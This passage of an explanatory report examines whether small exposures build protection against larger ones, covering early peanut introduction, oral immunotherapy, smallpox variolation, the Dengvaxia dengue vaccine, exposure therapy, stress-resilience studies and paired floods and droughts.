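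The researchers included children in the eating group's results even if they stopped eating peanuts or never started. Seven infants in that group reacted to their first test meal and never started, and nine others later stopped, mostly because of symptoms. Ten of these 16 were allergic at age five, and they account for practically all the allergy in the eating group. If the researchers had counted only the children who kept eating peanuts, the method would have looked almost perfect. However, they excluded 76 of the 834 infants they screened because a large skin reaction suggested that they were probably already allergic. Whether early peanuts would have helped or harmed those infants is unknown.

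Dust measurements may help explain why avoidance did so badly. Children in the avoidance group typically ate no peanut in their first two years, yet dust from their beds at age five contained peanut protein, about a twentieth as much as in the beds of the peanut eaters. If the dual-allergen hypothesis is right, avoidance removed the protective exposure but left some of the sensitizing exposure.

The protection from eating peanuts early lasted. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* (Ebere-Bank, Soyemi and Arcia-Diaz, 2026) reports that children who ate peanuts until age five and then stopped for a year still had 74% less peanut allergy at six than those who had avoided them. *Follow-up to Adolescence after Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* (2024) reports that at twelve, after years of eating or avoiding peanuts as they liked, 4.4% of the original eaters were allergic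 to peanuts, compared with 15.4% of the original avoiders. Ebere-Bank and colleagues note that eating peanuts early does not prevent eczema, asthma or other food allergies.

LEAP is strong evidence for early and regular exposure but weak evidence for gradual exposure. Infants who had no reaction on a skin test ate 2 grams of peanut protein, equal to about ten peanuts, in one sitting on the first day, and the weekly minimum never rose after that. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to a society is that tolerance is a good outcome here because peanuts are safe food and the danger comes from the body's own reaction. When the thing itself is dangerous, learning not to react is harmful, as in the case of the man with the faulty smoke alarm.

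### Did the new advice work outside the trial?

American doctors began to recommend feeding peanuts early to high-risk infants in 2015, and formal guidelines extended the advice to other infants in 2017. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues, 2025) looked for an effect in the health records of children under four. Doctors had diagnosed peanut allergy in 0.79% of children who entered the records between 2012 and 2014, and in 0.45% of those who entered between February 2017 and January 2019. The rate of diagnosis fell by 45% (95% confidence interval 34% to 54%). Each group had nearly 40,000 children, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

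This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed in those years could have contributed. The records do not show what the babies ate. They contain doctors' diagnoses, which can differ a great deal from the results of supervised test meals. In Europe, 13.1% of people report a food allergy, but 0.8% have one confirmed by a test meal, according to a meta-analysis cited by Rogalidou and Siahanidou (2026) in *Early-Life Nutrition*. HCPLive (2025) also quotes a caution that the participating practices may not represent American children in general.

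Knab (2025) reports in *Are Early Food Allergen Introduction Guidelines Helping to Reduce IgE-mediated Food Allergy?* that milk allergy also fell, but egg allergy did not. Eating peanuts does not protect against milk allergy, so either parents began to introduce several foods earlier or something unrelated to feeding contributed to the fall. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where the study's lead researchers work, announced that early exposure had prevented roughly one food allergy for every 200 infants exposed. That figure matches the fall in diagnoses among all the infants, but nobody counted how many of them had been exposed.

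Australia is a useful check because researchers there did record feeding. Between 2007 and 2018, the share of infants who ate peanut in their first year rose from 21.6% to 85.6%, yet peanut allergy fell by too little to rule out chance. Dumycz and colleagues suggest that eating peanuts regularly may matter as much as starting early. A British trial called EAT asked families to feed six allergenic foods to breastfed babies from three months, but only 42% managed it, and the full group showed no significant benefit. None of the babies who kept to the plan developed peanut allergy, compared with 2.5% of the comparison group. That difference may overstate the benefit, because babies who react to a food are among the most likely to drop out.

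### Raising the dose in people who are already allergic

Oral immunotherapy is graded exposure in the strict sense. An allergic child eats a very small amount of the food under medical supervision, repeats that dose regularly at home, and then returns for a slightly larger one. In most peanut trials, the dose rises every two weeks until it reaches a maintenance dose, which the child keeps taking. The *2024 CSACI Annual Scientific Meeting Book of Abstracts* (2025), from a Canadian allergy conference, gives the standard target as 300 milligrams of peanut protein, or about one and a half peanuts. The aim is usually to make an accidental bite survivable, and few of these children will ever eat peanuts freely.

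The doses given in peanut oral immunotherapy can themselves cause harm. *Safety and efficiency of peanut oral immunotherapy in preschool children* reports that up to 20% of patients have severe reactions, though these become less common as treatment continues. Higher maintenance doses lead to more reactions that need adrenaline, with no evidence of greater tolerance, and raising doses more slowly may lead to fewer. *Peanut Oral Immunotherapy in Children* describes 60 children who began treatment with toasted peanuts at an Italian hospital. Of these, 22 reached the goal of about three peanuts, typically after almost two years, 21 were still working towards it, and 17 had stopped treatment or were lost to follow-up. Eleven of the 60 had anaphylaxis during treatment.

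Allergists distinguish desensitization, in which a patient can eat the food safely as long as the regular doses continue, from sustained unresponsiveness, in which the protection remains after the doses have stopped for a while. *Omalizumab and Oral Immunotherapy in IgE-Mediated Food Allergy in Children* describes a milk trial by Wood and colleagues that tested for both. After 28 months, 44 of 57 patients could drink a substantial amount of milk. Those who passed continued the doses for another eight weeks, then stopped, and took the test again at month 32. Only 48.1% of the patients who had also received omalizumab, a drug that blocks IgE, were still unresponsive, compared with 35.7% of those who had received a placebo, so a large share of the earlier successes had depended on the daily dose.

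These results contrast sharply with LEAP's, although the foods and patients also differ. Most of the LEAP children were not yet allergic when they began, and a year without peanuts made little difference to them. Immunotherapy starts after the allergic response has formed, and often seems to suppress it without removing it. Anyone who claims that a society has adapted through repeated exposure should therefore say whether the protection would last through a period without exposure. A flood brigade that stays competent because it turns out every spring may only be desensitized in this sense, in which case its competence would fade over a few dry years.

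### Smallpox, and protection without the disease

Long before vaccines, people in parts of Asia and Africa protected themselves from smallpox by variolation. They infected a healthy person with material from a smallpox sore, often through a scratch in the skin. This usually caused a milder illness than breathing in the virus did, and survivors were immune. Variolation is probably the purest historical case of using a small dose of a hazard to prepare for a large one.

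Variolation reduced the risk of dying in a smallpox epidemic, but it carried risks of its own. Smallpox commonly killed 20 to 30% of the people who caught it. In the Boston epidemic of 1721, about 14% of those who caught it naturally died, compared with about 2% of those who were variolated. This comparison overstates the benefit, because some people who were not variolated never caught smallpox. About half the town did catch it, so an untreated resident had around a 7% risk of death. Variolation was still safer that year, but it would have been more dangerous than doing nothing in a town that smallpox was not going to reach. Variolated people could also infect their neighbours with full-strength smallpox, exposing people who had not agreed to the risk.

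In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease that milkmaids caught from cattle. When he later exposed the boy to smallpox, the boy did not fall ill. The two viruses are similar enough that immune memory of one protects against the other, but cowpox cannot turn into smallpox. Later vaccines used another related virus, vaccinia. In American surveys from the 1960s, about one in a million people died after a first vaccination, compared with roughly 20,000 in a million after variolation in Boston. Better medical care explains some of that difference, but far from all of it. Vaccination had drawbacks, including protection that faded and had to be renewed, but vaccinated people did not start smallpox outbreaks.

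Both methods count as exposure, so "exposure works" is too coarse a description. To become immune, the body only needed to meet certain molecular shapes, which didn't have to come from smallpox itself. Once someone found a way to supply those shapes without smallpox, variolation became very hard to justify, and Britain banned it in 1840. Psychologists who try to "inoculate" people with weakened forms of manipulation hope to separate the protective part from the harmful part in a similar way. This is possible only when someone knows, or discovers by chance, which part of the hazard produces the protection.

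### When the first infection makes the second worse

There are four types of dengue virus. Infection with one gives lasting immunity to that type but protects against the others for only three months to two years. After that, the person is at greater risk of severe dengue than before the first infection. Any dengue infection can become severe, but Paz-Bailey and colleagues report that a second is more likely to become severe than a first, third or fourth.

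A leading explanation is antibody-dependent enhancement. Antibodies from the first infection stick to the second type of virus but do not disable it. Some white blood cells have receptors that catch antibodies and whatever is attached to them, normally to help destroy it. With dengue, this helps live virus enter cells where it can multiply. The virus reaches higher levels in the blood and stays there longer. Other immune reactions add to the damage by making blood vessels leak, which can send the patient into shock.

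Dengvaxia, a vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur, contains weakened virus with components from all four types of dengue and was intended to protect against all four. In trials across ten countries, vaccinated children aged 9 to 16 had 93% less severe dengue over 25 months than those who received a placebo. The Philippines began vaccinating schoolchildren aged nine and ten in 2016. It had vaccinated more than 830,000 by November 2017, when Sanofi announced that the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of severe dengue in children who had never had dengue before vaccination.

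The company had not seen this earlier partly because it had taken blood before vaccination from only some of the children. It later developed a test that could usually tell past infection from vaccination, and used it on samples taken after the third dose. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the results over five years. In the table, 1 means the same risk as with a placebo, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

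| Children | Hospital admission for dengue | Severe dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Infected before, aged 9–16 | 0.21 (0.14–0.31) | 0.16 (0.07–0.37) |
| Never infected, aged 9–16 | 1.41 (0.74–2.68) | 2.44 (0.47–12.56) |
| Never infected, aged 2–16 | 1.75 (1.14–2.70) | 2.87 (1.09–7.61) |

The vaccine's benefit to children who had already had dengue is beyond reasonable doubt, but its harm to the others is less certain. For ages 9 to 16, the group closest to the Philippine children, the uncertainty intervals include both a moderate benefit and a large harm. They exclude the possibility of no effect only when younger children are added. The most likely explanation is that the vaccine acted as a silent first infection, so that the first real infection behaved like a second. Consistent with this, vaccinated children who were hospitalized with their first dengue infection had much the same symptoms as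 unvaccinated children with a second. Also, among the unvaccinated, a past infection was associated with a 176% higher risk of severe dengue, not far from the 132% increase that the vaccine seemed to cause in children who had never been infected.

Flasche and colleagues estimated what this meant for the Philippines, assuming that 85% of the vaccinated children had already had dengue. Over five years, the programme would cut severe cases among the vaccinated children by about 71%, preventing roughly ten for each one it caused. But the vaccine would cause about 28% of the severe cases that still occurred. These figures are rough because Flasche and colleagues leave out the wide uncertainty in the trial results and assume one dose is equivalent to three, although about half the children had received only one. No one can tell whether the vaccine caused a particular child's illness.

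The problem was hidden in the average results, which showed that Dengvaxia reduced hospital admissions by 59% across all the children in the two main trials, according to Sanchez-Guanilo, Contreras and Arce-Huamani (2026) in *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines*. It was also hard to detect early because the extra risk appeared only about two years after the first dose, when the main measurement of the vaccine's effectiveness was ending. Anyone who claims that an exposure has strengthened a population should check the results separately for people with different histories, and keep checking after the first good results.

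When the Philippines suspended the programme, the public lost trust in the dengue vaccine and also became more anxious about vaccines in general. The American committee recommended a medical remedy that was fairly simple in principle, which was to give Dengvaxia only to children with laboratory evidence of a past infection. In a model of Puerto Rico that assumed half of nine-year-olds had already had dengue, vaccination after a good screening test prevented 57 hospital admissions for each one it caused. Few places adopted this approach, and Sanofi has since announced that it is ending production for lack of demand.

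### The first strain leaves a mark

Influenza is a milder case of early exposure shaping later responses. Flu viruses change constantly, so people encounter many versions in a lifetime. When a new version infects someone, memory cells from an early infection respond to features it shares with the old one, often before better-matched new cells have had time to multiply. The American virologist Thomas Francis called this "original antigenic sin" in 1960. The usual term now is immune imprinting, which is fairer because the effect can help as well as hinder.

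In 2016, Gostic, Ambrose and colleagues studied severe human cases of two bird flu viruses, H5N1 and H7N9. H5N1 is related to the flu strains that circulated among people before 1968, and H7N9 to the strain that took over that year. People born before 1968 made up most of the severe H7N9 cases, and people born later made up most of the severe H5N1 cases. The researchers estimated that a childhood infection with a strain related to the bird flu virus cut the risk of severe illness by about 75%, even decades later and against a virus the patients had never encountered. This carry-over is valuable, but it depended on which flu happened to be circulating when they were children.

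## When does facing fear or stress in steps help, and when does it sensitise?

In exposure therapy, frightened people gradually face something that is nearly always harmless, and many become less afraid. Researchers disagree about whether living through real hardship, such as a bereavement, an epidemic or a hurricane, makes later hardship easier or harder to bear. The evidence from therapy is much stronger, but it has little bearing on real hazards.

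### Working up to a spider

Exposure therapy treats phobias and other anxiety disorders by having people repeatedly face what they fear in a safe place. The therapist and patient first rank the feared situations by how frightening they are. In an example from *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, someone with social anxiety might rank meeting two or three friends lowest and giving a public talk highest.

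Kodzaga, Dere and Zlomuzica (2023), in *Generalization of beneficial exposure effects to untreated stimuli from another fear category*, used a list of 14 steps for people afraid of spiders. The first was looking at a house spider in a glass from a metre and a half away. Later steps included touching the spider with a pencil, then a thick glove, then a fingertip. In the last step, the spider walked across the participant's bare hand. The experimenter demonstrated each step first. The treatment took at most two hours.

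The researchers randomly assigned 50 volunteers to this treatment or to a waiting list, and scored how close they dared to go to a spider, from 0 (refusing to enter the room) to 13 (moving the spider into a jar). The treated group's average score rose from 5.3 to 9.2, and the waiting-list group's from 4.9 to 5.5. The final gap was about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological treatment. However, the researchers tested people only one day after treatment, and compared them only with untreated people.

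All the volunteers were also afraid of heights, which nobody treated. When they climbed a church tower for the second time, the group treated for fear of spiders got 2.4 stages further than before, and the untreated group got 1.2 stages further. So roughly half of the treated group's improvement came from having climbed the tower once already, and the rest may be carry-over from the spider treatment. The treated group reported no less fear on the tower than the untreated group, so the carry-over was mostly a willingness to keep climbing.

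### Testing a prediction

Kodzaga's volunteers repeated each step until their fear dropped to 30 on a scale of 100. This reflects an older theory that fear has to subside during a session for the benefit to last. Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014) dispute this theory in *Maximizing exposure therapy*. In several studies they review, how far people's fear fell during treatment did not predict how afraid they were at follow-up. They think the benefit depends on surprise instead.

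Before each step, therefore, the patient makes a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. "Everyone will ignore me" is more useful than "I will get anxious", which will probably come true. One patient, referred to as Roberto, had unwanted images of smothering his baby son. He believed he would never do it, but he put the chance that he would try at 80% if he rested his hand on the sleeping baby's neck for ten minutes. He did so, and nothing happened. After each exercise, his therapist asked what he had expected, what had happened and what had surprised him.

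On this theory, treatment does not erase the fear. A woman with a fear of dogs has learned that dogs bite. Treatment gives her a second memory, that dogs usually don't, and the two compete whenever she meets a dog. Psychologists call this inhibitory learning, because the new memory holds back the old one. It would explain why fear so often returns, which can happen in four ways:

- Time passes. Someone who has overcome a fear of flying may find that it has come back after a long period without flying.
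- The setting changes. If the woman practised only with her therapist beside her, she may be frightened again when she meets a dog alone.
- Something else goes wrong. After a car accident, a person may go back to dreading questions at work meetings.
- The danger turns out to be real. One more bite can bring the fear back very quickly.

Craske and her colleagues therefore vary the practice, using different places, times of day and dogs. It is less clear that such refinements improve results. *Examination of the Benefits of Inhibitory Retrieval Strategies and Associated Mechanisms*, a dissertation that includes a meta-analysis, concludes that they help in therapy but does not establish which works best. *Great expectations*, a dissertation on post-traumatic stress disorder, found that exposure therapy worked but that the refinements did not improve it. Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann (2023)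 wrote in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* that causal evidence for the role of surprise was still hard to find. Exposure therapy does have room for improvement, since about 30% of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder still have symptoms at a clinical level afterwards, according to *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*.

### Do the steps have to be gradual?

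Exposure apparently doesn't have to be very gradual to help. *Single-Session Therapy by Appointment for the Treatment of Anxiety Disorders* reviews six trials in adults with phobias that compared a single three-hour session with four or five sessions lasting five to eight hours in total. Patients improved either way, but each trial had only 28 to 55 people, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. Wright, Tindall and colleagues (2022) found the same in a national trial with children, *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi-session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)*.

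A single session can still contain many steps, as Kodzaga's did. In *Desensitizing Anxiety Through Imperceptible Change*, people afraid of public speaking began by talking to one virtual counsellor, who slowly turned into a seated audience. One such session did at least as well as five ordinary ones on most measures, with mostly moderate effects (the largest was 0.62 standard deviations). These trials show that people don't need days or weeks between steps, but they don't show whether people need the steps at all.

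In two experiments, Craske's group had people with a fear of spiders or heights face the situations they feared in random order, without waiting for fear to fall. They were more anxious during treatment than people who followed the usual order, but their fear was less likely to return later. A third experiment, on fear of contamination, found only a trend in the same direction. The group still usually starts with the easiest situation, because otherwise some patients refuse treatment. So the main advantage of a gentle start may be that people agree to it. This reason for going gradually matters much less outside the clinic, where hazards such as floods come without people's consent.

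### Fear that is larger than the danger

House spiders are harmless, so the volunteers who let one walk over their hands didn't need resistance to venom, and they gained none. Exposure therapy works because the patient's prediction is false. If Roberto's 80% estimate had been sound, the exercise would have been a very bad idea.

Craske's group sometimes includes a small amount of the feared outcome in treatment. They encourage socially anxious patients to seek out an occasional rejection, so that the next one does not bring back all the old fear. In their laboratory experiments, people who received an occasional electric shock or something similarly unpleasant while unlearning a fear were slower to relearn it. A rejection is survivable and soon over, but they consider this approach unethical where the outcome could be another trauma, as in combat.

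Exposure therapy therefore succeeds when a person reacts less, but reacting less to a real hazard is only habituation. A town that stops worrying about its river after ten dry years has been through something like exposure therapy, but its flood walls are no higher than before.

### The monkeys that left home for an hour

Experiments with real stressors are rare for ethical reasons, and the best known used young squirrel monkeys. *Nonlinear relationship between early life stress exposure and subsequent resilience in monkeys* (Parker, Buckmaster and colleagues, 2019) compared five groups totalling 62 monkeys. Monkeys in four of the groups spent an hour a week away from their family group for ten weeks. Ten weeks after the last session, the researchers put every monkey in an unfamiliar cage with its mother for half an hour on each of five days to see how it coped.

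| During the ten sessions | Stressors | Monkeys | Later, compared with undisturbed monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed at home undisturbed | 0 | 20 | – |
| Left home with mother | 1 | 10 | Calmer |
| Left home without mother | 2 | 11 | Calmer |
| Left home without mother, after a dummy injection | 3 | 11 | About the same |
| Left home without mother, after an injection of an anti-anxiety drug | 3 | 10 | About the same |

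"Calmer" here means that by the last few days the monkeys clung less to their mothers and explored more toys. Their stress hormone also rose less after the first day in the strange cage, though not after the last. The researchers describe the result as a J-shaped curve, in which moderate early stress is better than none or a lot.

The monkeys with three stressors did not show the benefit, but they did no worse than those that had stayed at home. So the experiment is evidence that a little stress can strengthen, but not that a lot sensitizes. Counting stressors is a crude way to measure a dose, especially when one of the three was an injection that, in half the cases, contained an anti-anxiety drug. The researchers took the monkeys with one or two stressors from their earlier studies, so they did not test all the groups side by side. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*,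 a review that considers using the method on orphaned apes, notes that a single team carried out the whole series of squirrel monkey studies.

Longer separations can look similar even when they do harm. In *Social isolation disrupts hippocampal neurogenesis in young non-human primates*, researchers isolated young marmosets for one or three weeks. Their stress hormone rose at first, fell while they were still alone, and was normal once they rejoined their families. Yet isolation had disrupted the growth of new brain cells, so someone who measured only the hormone might have wrongly concluded that the marmosets had adapted.

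Stress inoculation training, which the psychologist Donald Meichenbaum developed in the 1970s, applies a similar idea to people in three stages. A trainee firefighter, for example, might learn how stress affects breathing and judgement, then practise ways of staying calm, and finally use them in a smoke-filled training building. Because the teaching comes before the exposure, good results from the whole course don't show that the exposure helped. To test that, a trial would have to compare the full course with the same teaching without the smoke. Animal research can't easily answer the question because, according to *Seeding Stress Resilience through Inoculation*, researchers have used so many different stressors, both to inoculate animals and to test them, that they have not agreed on a standard model.

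### What would count as steeling?

Researchers call it steeling when earlier adversity weakens the effect of later adversity, and stress sensitization when it strengthens that effect. A simple equation separates these from a third possibility:

symptoms = a + b × past + c × recent + d × past × recent

Here "past" and "recent" count the bad events in a person's life. Suppose a burglary adds 4 points of distress in someone who has had an easy life. If it adds only 2 points in someone who has had a hard life, d is negative (steeling). If it adds 6, d is positive (sensitization). If it adds 4 points in both, but the person with the hard life was already more distressed, b is positive and d is zero. That person has accumulated damage but has not become more sensitive. Much of the disagreement comes from studies that measure b and draw conclusions about d.

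The most cited evidence for steeling is a 2010 study by Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Cohen Silver, who followed 2,398 members of an American internet panel for up to three years. Recent misfortunes harmed the mental health of people with a moderate amount of earlier adversity less than that of people who had had none or a great deal, according to the summary in *Steeling or Sensitizing?* (Kok, Twisk and colleagues, 2021). In later laboratory tests, people with moderate adversity also found holding a hand in icy water less painful, according to *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger*.

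This evidence is observational, and people who report no misfortunes are an unusual group. Someone with few relatives and friends, for example, has fewer bereavements to report and fewer people to turn to when something goes wrong. Such a person would cope badly with a new shock, and too little adversity would wrongly appear to be the cause.

### Two hurricanes in Florida

Holman and Silver later worked on a study that suggested the opposite. In *Association Between Repeated Exposure to Hurricanes and Mental Health*, Garfin, Thompson and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,637 Florida residents in September 2017, in the 60 hours before Hurricane Irma made landfall. They repeated the survey a month after Irma and again in the autumn of 2018, two to three weeks after Hurricane Michael, when 1,113 of the residents responded.

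People who lost property in Hurricanes Irma and Michael, knew someone who had, or watched many hours of coverage had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Symptoms after Irma strongly predicted symptoms after Michael. On a five-point scale, each extra point after Irma was associated with an extra 0.42 points after Michael. The researchers concluded that repeated exposure had sensitized people to hurricanes rather than helping them get used to them.

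The timing of the surveys is a strength. Most disaster studies begin after the disaster and rely on people's memories of their lives before it. Here the researchers already had records of earlier depression and anxiety, and could allow for them. They had also drawn their sample from a panel recruited at random, so it was not limited to people who wanted to talk about hurricanes.

But the published model has no term like d. It adds up the effects of the two storms without testing whether Michael had a greater effect on people whom Irma had already hurt. Losses in Irma had no clear direct link to symptoms after Michael (−0.04, 95% interval −0.14 to 0.05). They were linked only through the symptoms that people already had after Irma. That fits sensitization, but it fits lasting distress just as well, and it would also fit if some people are more easily distressed by any storm. Only 117 of those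 who answered the third survey had been directly exposed to Michael, so even a model with the right term would have had little data for estimating it. The link with news coverage may also run in both directions, because distressed people watch more of it.

The surveys also measured distress, not competence. A woman who lies awake in hurricane season may be better prepared than her neighbours, with shutters and a full tank of petrol. How distressed people feel therefore doesn't show whether their communities have learned from disasters.

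### Longer studies, mixed answers

Kok and colleagues did test for d, in a 16-year study of 2,069 Dutch people aged 55 to 84 at the start. The more bad events people had already been through, the less a recent one added to their depressive symptoms. This is steeling by the definition above. But b was positive, so people who had been through more bad events had more symptoms overall. In the opening section's terms, their experience had not left them stronger than if they had been spared it.

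Even the steeling effect may be partly a result of the scale used. The researchers had sound statistical reasons for analysing the logarithm of the symptom score, but on a logarithmic scale the same increase counts for less in someone who starts higher. Suppose a bereavement adds 3 points to everyone's score. Someone who starts at 3 rises to 6, an increase of 100%, while someone who starts at 9 rises to 12, an increase of only 33%. The second person would seem steeled despite being just as affected.

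Other studies disagree. In *Sensitization or inoculation*, Luo, Zhang and Roberts (2021) found no benefit from moderate childhood adversity in two large samples of middle-aged and older Americans. In the older sample, chronic stress was more strongly linked to neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress) in people who remembered more childhood adversity, which is closer to sensitization. But anxious people may remember their childhoods as worse. In *Lifetime stressor exposure, executive functioning, and internalizing symptoms during emerging adulthood*, Wright, Rebello and colleagues (2026) found neither a benefit nor sensitization among 203 young adults. Their estimate of d was −0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.03. They questioned people only once, and most were students, who had presumably coped well enough to get into university.

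In *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity*, Davies, Cao and colleagues (2025) observed 238 families with preschool children and rated how intrusive, detached or unresponsive the parents were, rather than relying on memory. A year later, the children whose parents had been moderately difficult were best at understanding emotions and controlling their impulses, and these skills predicted fewer psychological problems the year after. Children with the most difficult parents did much worse. This is some of the better evidence that moderate adversity can help, though "moderate" means moderate among these families. Davies and colleagues also mention an earlier study of adolescents in which researchers found a similar pattern at one point in time, but not when they followed the adolescents over time.

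People can also mistake a fading reaction for steeling. Chan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Variability in the psychological impact of four waves of COVID-19*, analysed 60,775 conversations from a text counselling service for young people in Hong Kong. In the first three waves of infection, more people brought up the pandemic when case numbers rose. In the fourth, case numbers made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that people had become habituated, and that this may be a form of resilience. It could be, if the earlier alarm was excessive or people had found ways to live with the restrictions. But use of the whole service fell sharply as the fourth wave began, and the data don't include people who had given up on counselling.

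### Conditions that seem to matter

Psychologists often say that stress strengthens people when they have some control over it. Patients in exposure therapy have control, since they agree to each step and can stop, but the squirrel monkeys had none and still benefited. Among the Dutch participants, steeling was weaker in those who felt more in control of their lives. Kok and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they tentatively suggest that it helps to accept that some things are beyond one's control. Most of the events they counted were deaths and illnesses, which a sense of control could not have prevented. Control probably matters more when people can use it to improve their situation.

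Predictability has somewhat better support. *Science with Seymour Levine* describes an experiment in which researchers took newborn rodents from their mothers for eight hours a day. The pups' stress hormone rose after the first separation but not after the next two, although their blood sugar still fell each time. The proposed explanation is that the pups had learned their mother would come back. Craske's group, however, deliberately leaves some patients uncertain about how long an exposure will last. The patients know in advance that this will happen and that they are safe. People seem to tolerate not knowing the details, or even benefit from it, when they can rely on the outcome.

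The squirrel monkeys were separated for an hour at a time and had the rest of the week to recover. Floridians had a year between Hurricanes Irma and Michael, yet those with the most symptoms after Irma still tended to have the most after Michael. A quiet interval allows recovery but doesn't guarantee it, so anyone spacing out exposures would need to check that people have recovered before the next one.

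Company also helps. *The Neurobiology of Infant Attachment-Trauma and Disruption of Parent–Infant Interactions* reports that a secure bond with a parent dampens an infant's stress response more than a bond with an abusive parent does. The monkeys that left home with their mothers benefited as clearly as those that went alone. But support can also hide a lack of progress. Craske and colleagues warn that a patient who always practises with the therapist in the room may learn only that the therapist makes things safe, so they phase out such help before treatment ends. Similarly, if a government rescues its banks in each small crisis, nobody will know how much the banks have learned until a crisis comes that the government cannot afford.

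## Do societies that live through small disasters cope better with larger ones?

Societies usually cope better with a second flood or drought if it is about the size of the first, but what they learned from the first is seldom enough if the second is far larger. The best evidence comes from *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (2022), in which Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues compared 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts from around the world. The two events in each pair struck the same place, on average 16 years apart.

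### Scoring 45 pairs of disasters

The researchers attributed the harm from each event to three things. The first was the event's severity, such as how much rain fell. The second was how many people and how much property lay in its path. (Disaster researchers call this "exposure", but elsewhere in this report the word means contact with a hazard.) The third was vulnerability, or how easily those people and buildings were harmed, for example because nobody expected a flood or the warning came late. The researchers also rated "management shortcomings", such as levees that worked poorly.

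Local experts wrote a report on each pair. A core group then scored how each factor had changed between the two events, from −2 for a large decrease to +2 for a large increase. Where figures could be compared, a change of less than about 50% usually counted as small. The local experts checked the scores for their own pair, and then all the authors reviewed the whole table.

Vulnerability fell in 80% of the pairs and management shortcomings fell in 71%, so most places improved after the first disaster. Whether they improved enough depended largely on the second disaster.

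| Second event, compared with the first | Pairs | Less harm | About the same | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder or about as severe | 27 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Somewhat more severe | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Far more severe | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Jakarta is one city where a later flood did less harm than an earlier one. The 2007 flood, of a size expected about once in 50 years, killed 79 people and caused €1.3 billion of direct damage. The 2013 flood killed 38 and caused €0.76 billion. Between the two, the authorities mapped the areas at risk and trained residents to respond, and Indonesia set up a national disaster agency. But the 2013 flood was also milder, of a size expected about once in 30 years, and there were fewer people and less property in its path. Nobody can say how much each of these changes contributed to the drop in deaths.

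Drought cost Central Europe €17.1 billion in 2003 and €2.2 billion in 2015, although the 2015 drought covered a larger area. Officials had drawn up better plans after 2003, and in 2015 they kept many reservoirs full until the start of summer and restricted irrigation. However, the 2015 drought was also less severe, so better planning may not explain all of the drop in cost. It reached −1.18 on an index where lower numbers mean drier conditions, compared with −1.62 in 2003.

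Pairs in which both events were about equally severe are a fairer test. In eight of these pairs, vulnerability had fallen and the second event did less harm. In five of the eight, though, fewer people or less property was also exposed. One of the other three is an earlier pair of floods in Jakarta, in 2002 and 2007. Far more people and property were exposed to the second flood, yet it did less harm, which is good evidence that preparation helped. Between two Californian droughts, vulnerability also fell, but exposure rose so much that the second did more harm.

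Preparation seems to work better against floods than against droughts. Among the floods, changes in vulnerability correlated with changes in harm (0.60), but among the droughts there was no significant correlation. Kreibich and colleagues suggest that relieving drought in one sector can cause shortages in another. Irrigation, for instance, saves farmers' crops but leaves less water for households.

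### When the second event is far larger

Malmö, Sweden, flooded in 2010 after rain expected about once in 24 years. In 2014, rain expected about once in 135 years overwhelmed the sewers in the densest parts of the city and filled basements, and direct damage rose from about €6 million to €66 million. After a two-year drought in 2003–2004, Cape Town gained a new dam and developed plans for restricting water use and raising prices. The next drought lasted about twice as long and nearly exhausted the city's water reserves.

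The researchers give two reasons for this pattern. First, sewers, levees and reservoirs work only up to a certain limit, which engineers tend to set based on past events. (Levees can also encourage people to build on flood plains, which puts more property at risk.) Second, people give too much weight to the kind of disaster they have lived through, so governments usually act after a disaster and rarely prepare for one that nobody remembers.

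Malmö and Cape Town may still have learned something from the first event. A much bigger flood would do more damage almost anywhere, so the right comparison is with the damage it would have done if the earlier one had never happened, which nobody can observe. But in six of the seven pairs, any protection carried over from the smaller event was too weak to offset the increase in size.

How much more severe the second event is may matter a good deal. Harm did not rise in 6 of 11 pairs when the second event was only somewhat more severe, compared with 1 of 7 when it was far more severe. This fits the idea that societies can keep up with hazards that grow in modest steps, but with so few pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance.

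### Barcelona and the Danube

A more severe event did less harm in only two pairs. The 2013 Danube flood in Germany and Austria had a peak flow 31% higher at one gauge than the 2002 flood, but damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. Between the floods, the two countries had spent around €3.6 billion on flood protection and introduced new laws and building codes. They had also improved their forecasts and reorganised their warning and emergency services to work together across borders.

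After a flood in 1995, Barcelona spent about €136 million on structural measures under a new sewerage plan. It also installed a system that monitors rain and water levels and adjusts the drains as a storm develops. A flood in 2018 caused €3.5 million of damage, compared with €33.6 million in 1995. However, the 2018 storm brought an average of 45 millimetres of rain over 21 hours, while the 1995 storm brought 38 millimetres over 4 hours. Drains generally handle slow rain better, so damage might have fallen even without these changes, unless the 2018 storm contained short, intense bursts that don't show up in the averages.

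Both cases involved a lot of money, and in each the second event was only somewhat more severe than the first. They show that a society can prepare faster than a hazard grows, but not that it can prepare in this way for a much larger one.

### Would these places have improved anyway?

The pairs have no comparison group of similar places that escaped the first disaster. Kreibich, Schröter and colleagues (2023) found cases for *Panta Rhei benchmark dataset* through conference talks and personal contacts, aiming for variety, so the 45 pairs are not a random sample. The experts knew how the second event had turned out when they judged the preparations for it, which may have influenced their scores. In *Investigating Socio-Hydrological Feedbacks in Drought and Flood Risk Adaptation*, Barendrecht, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, acknowledge that the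 data leave the underlying processes unclear and use a computer model to explore them.

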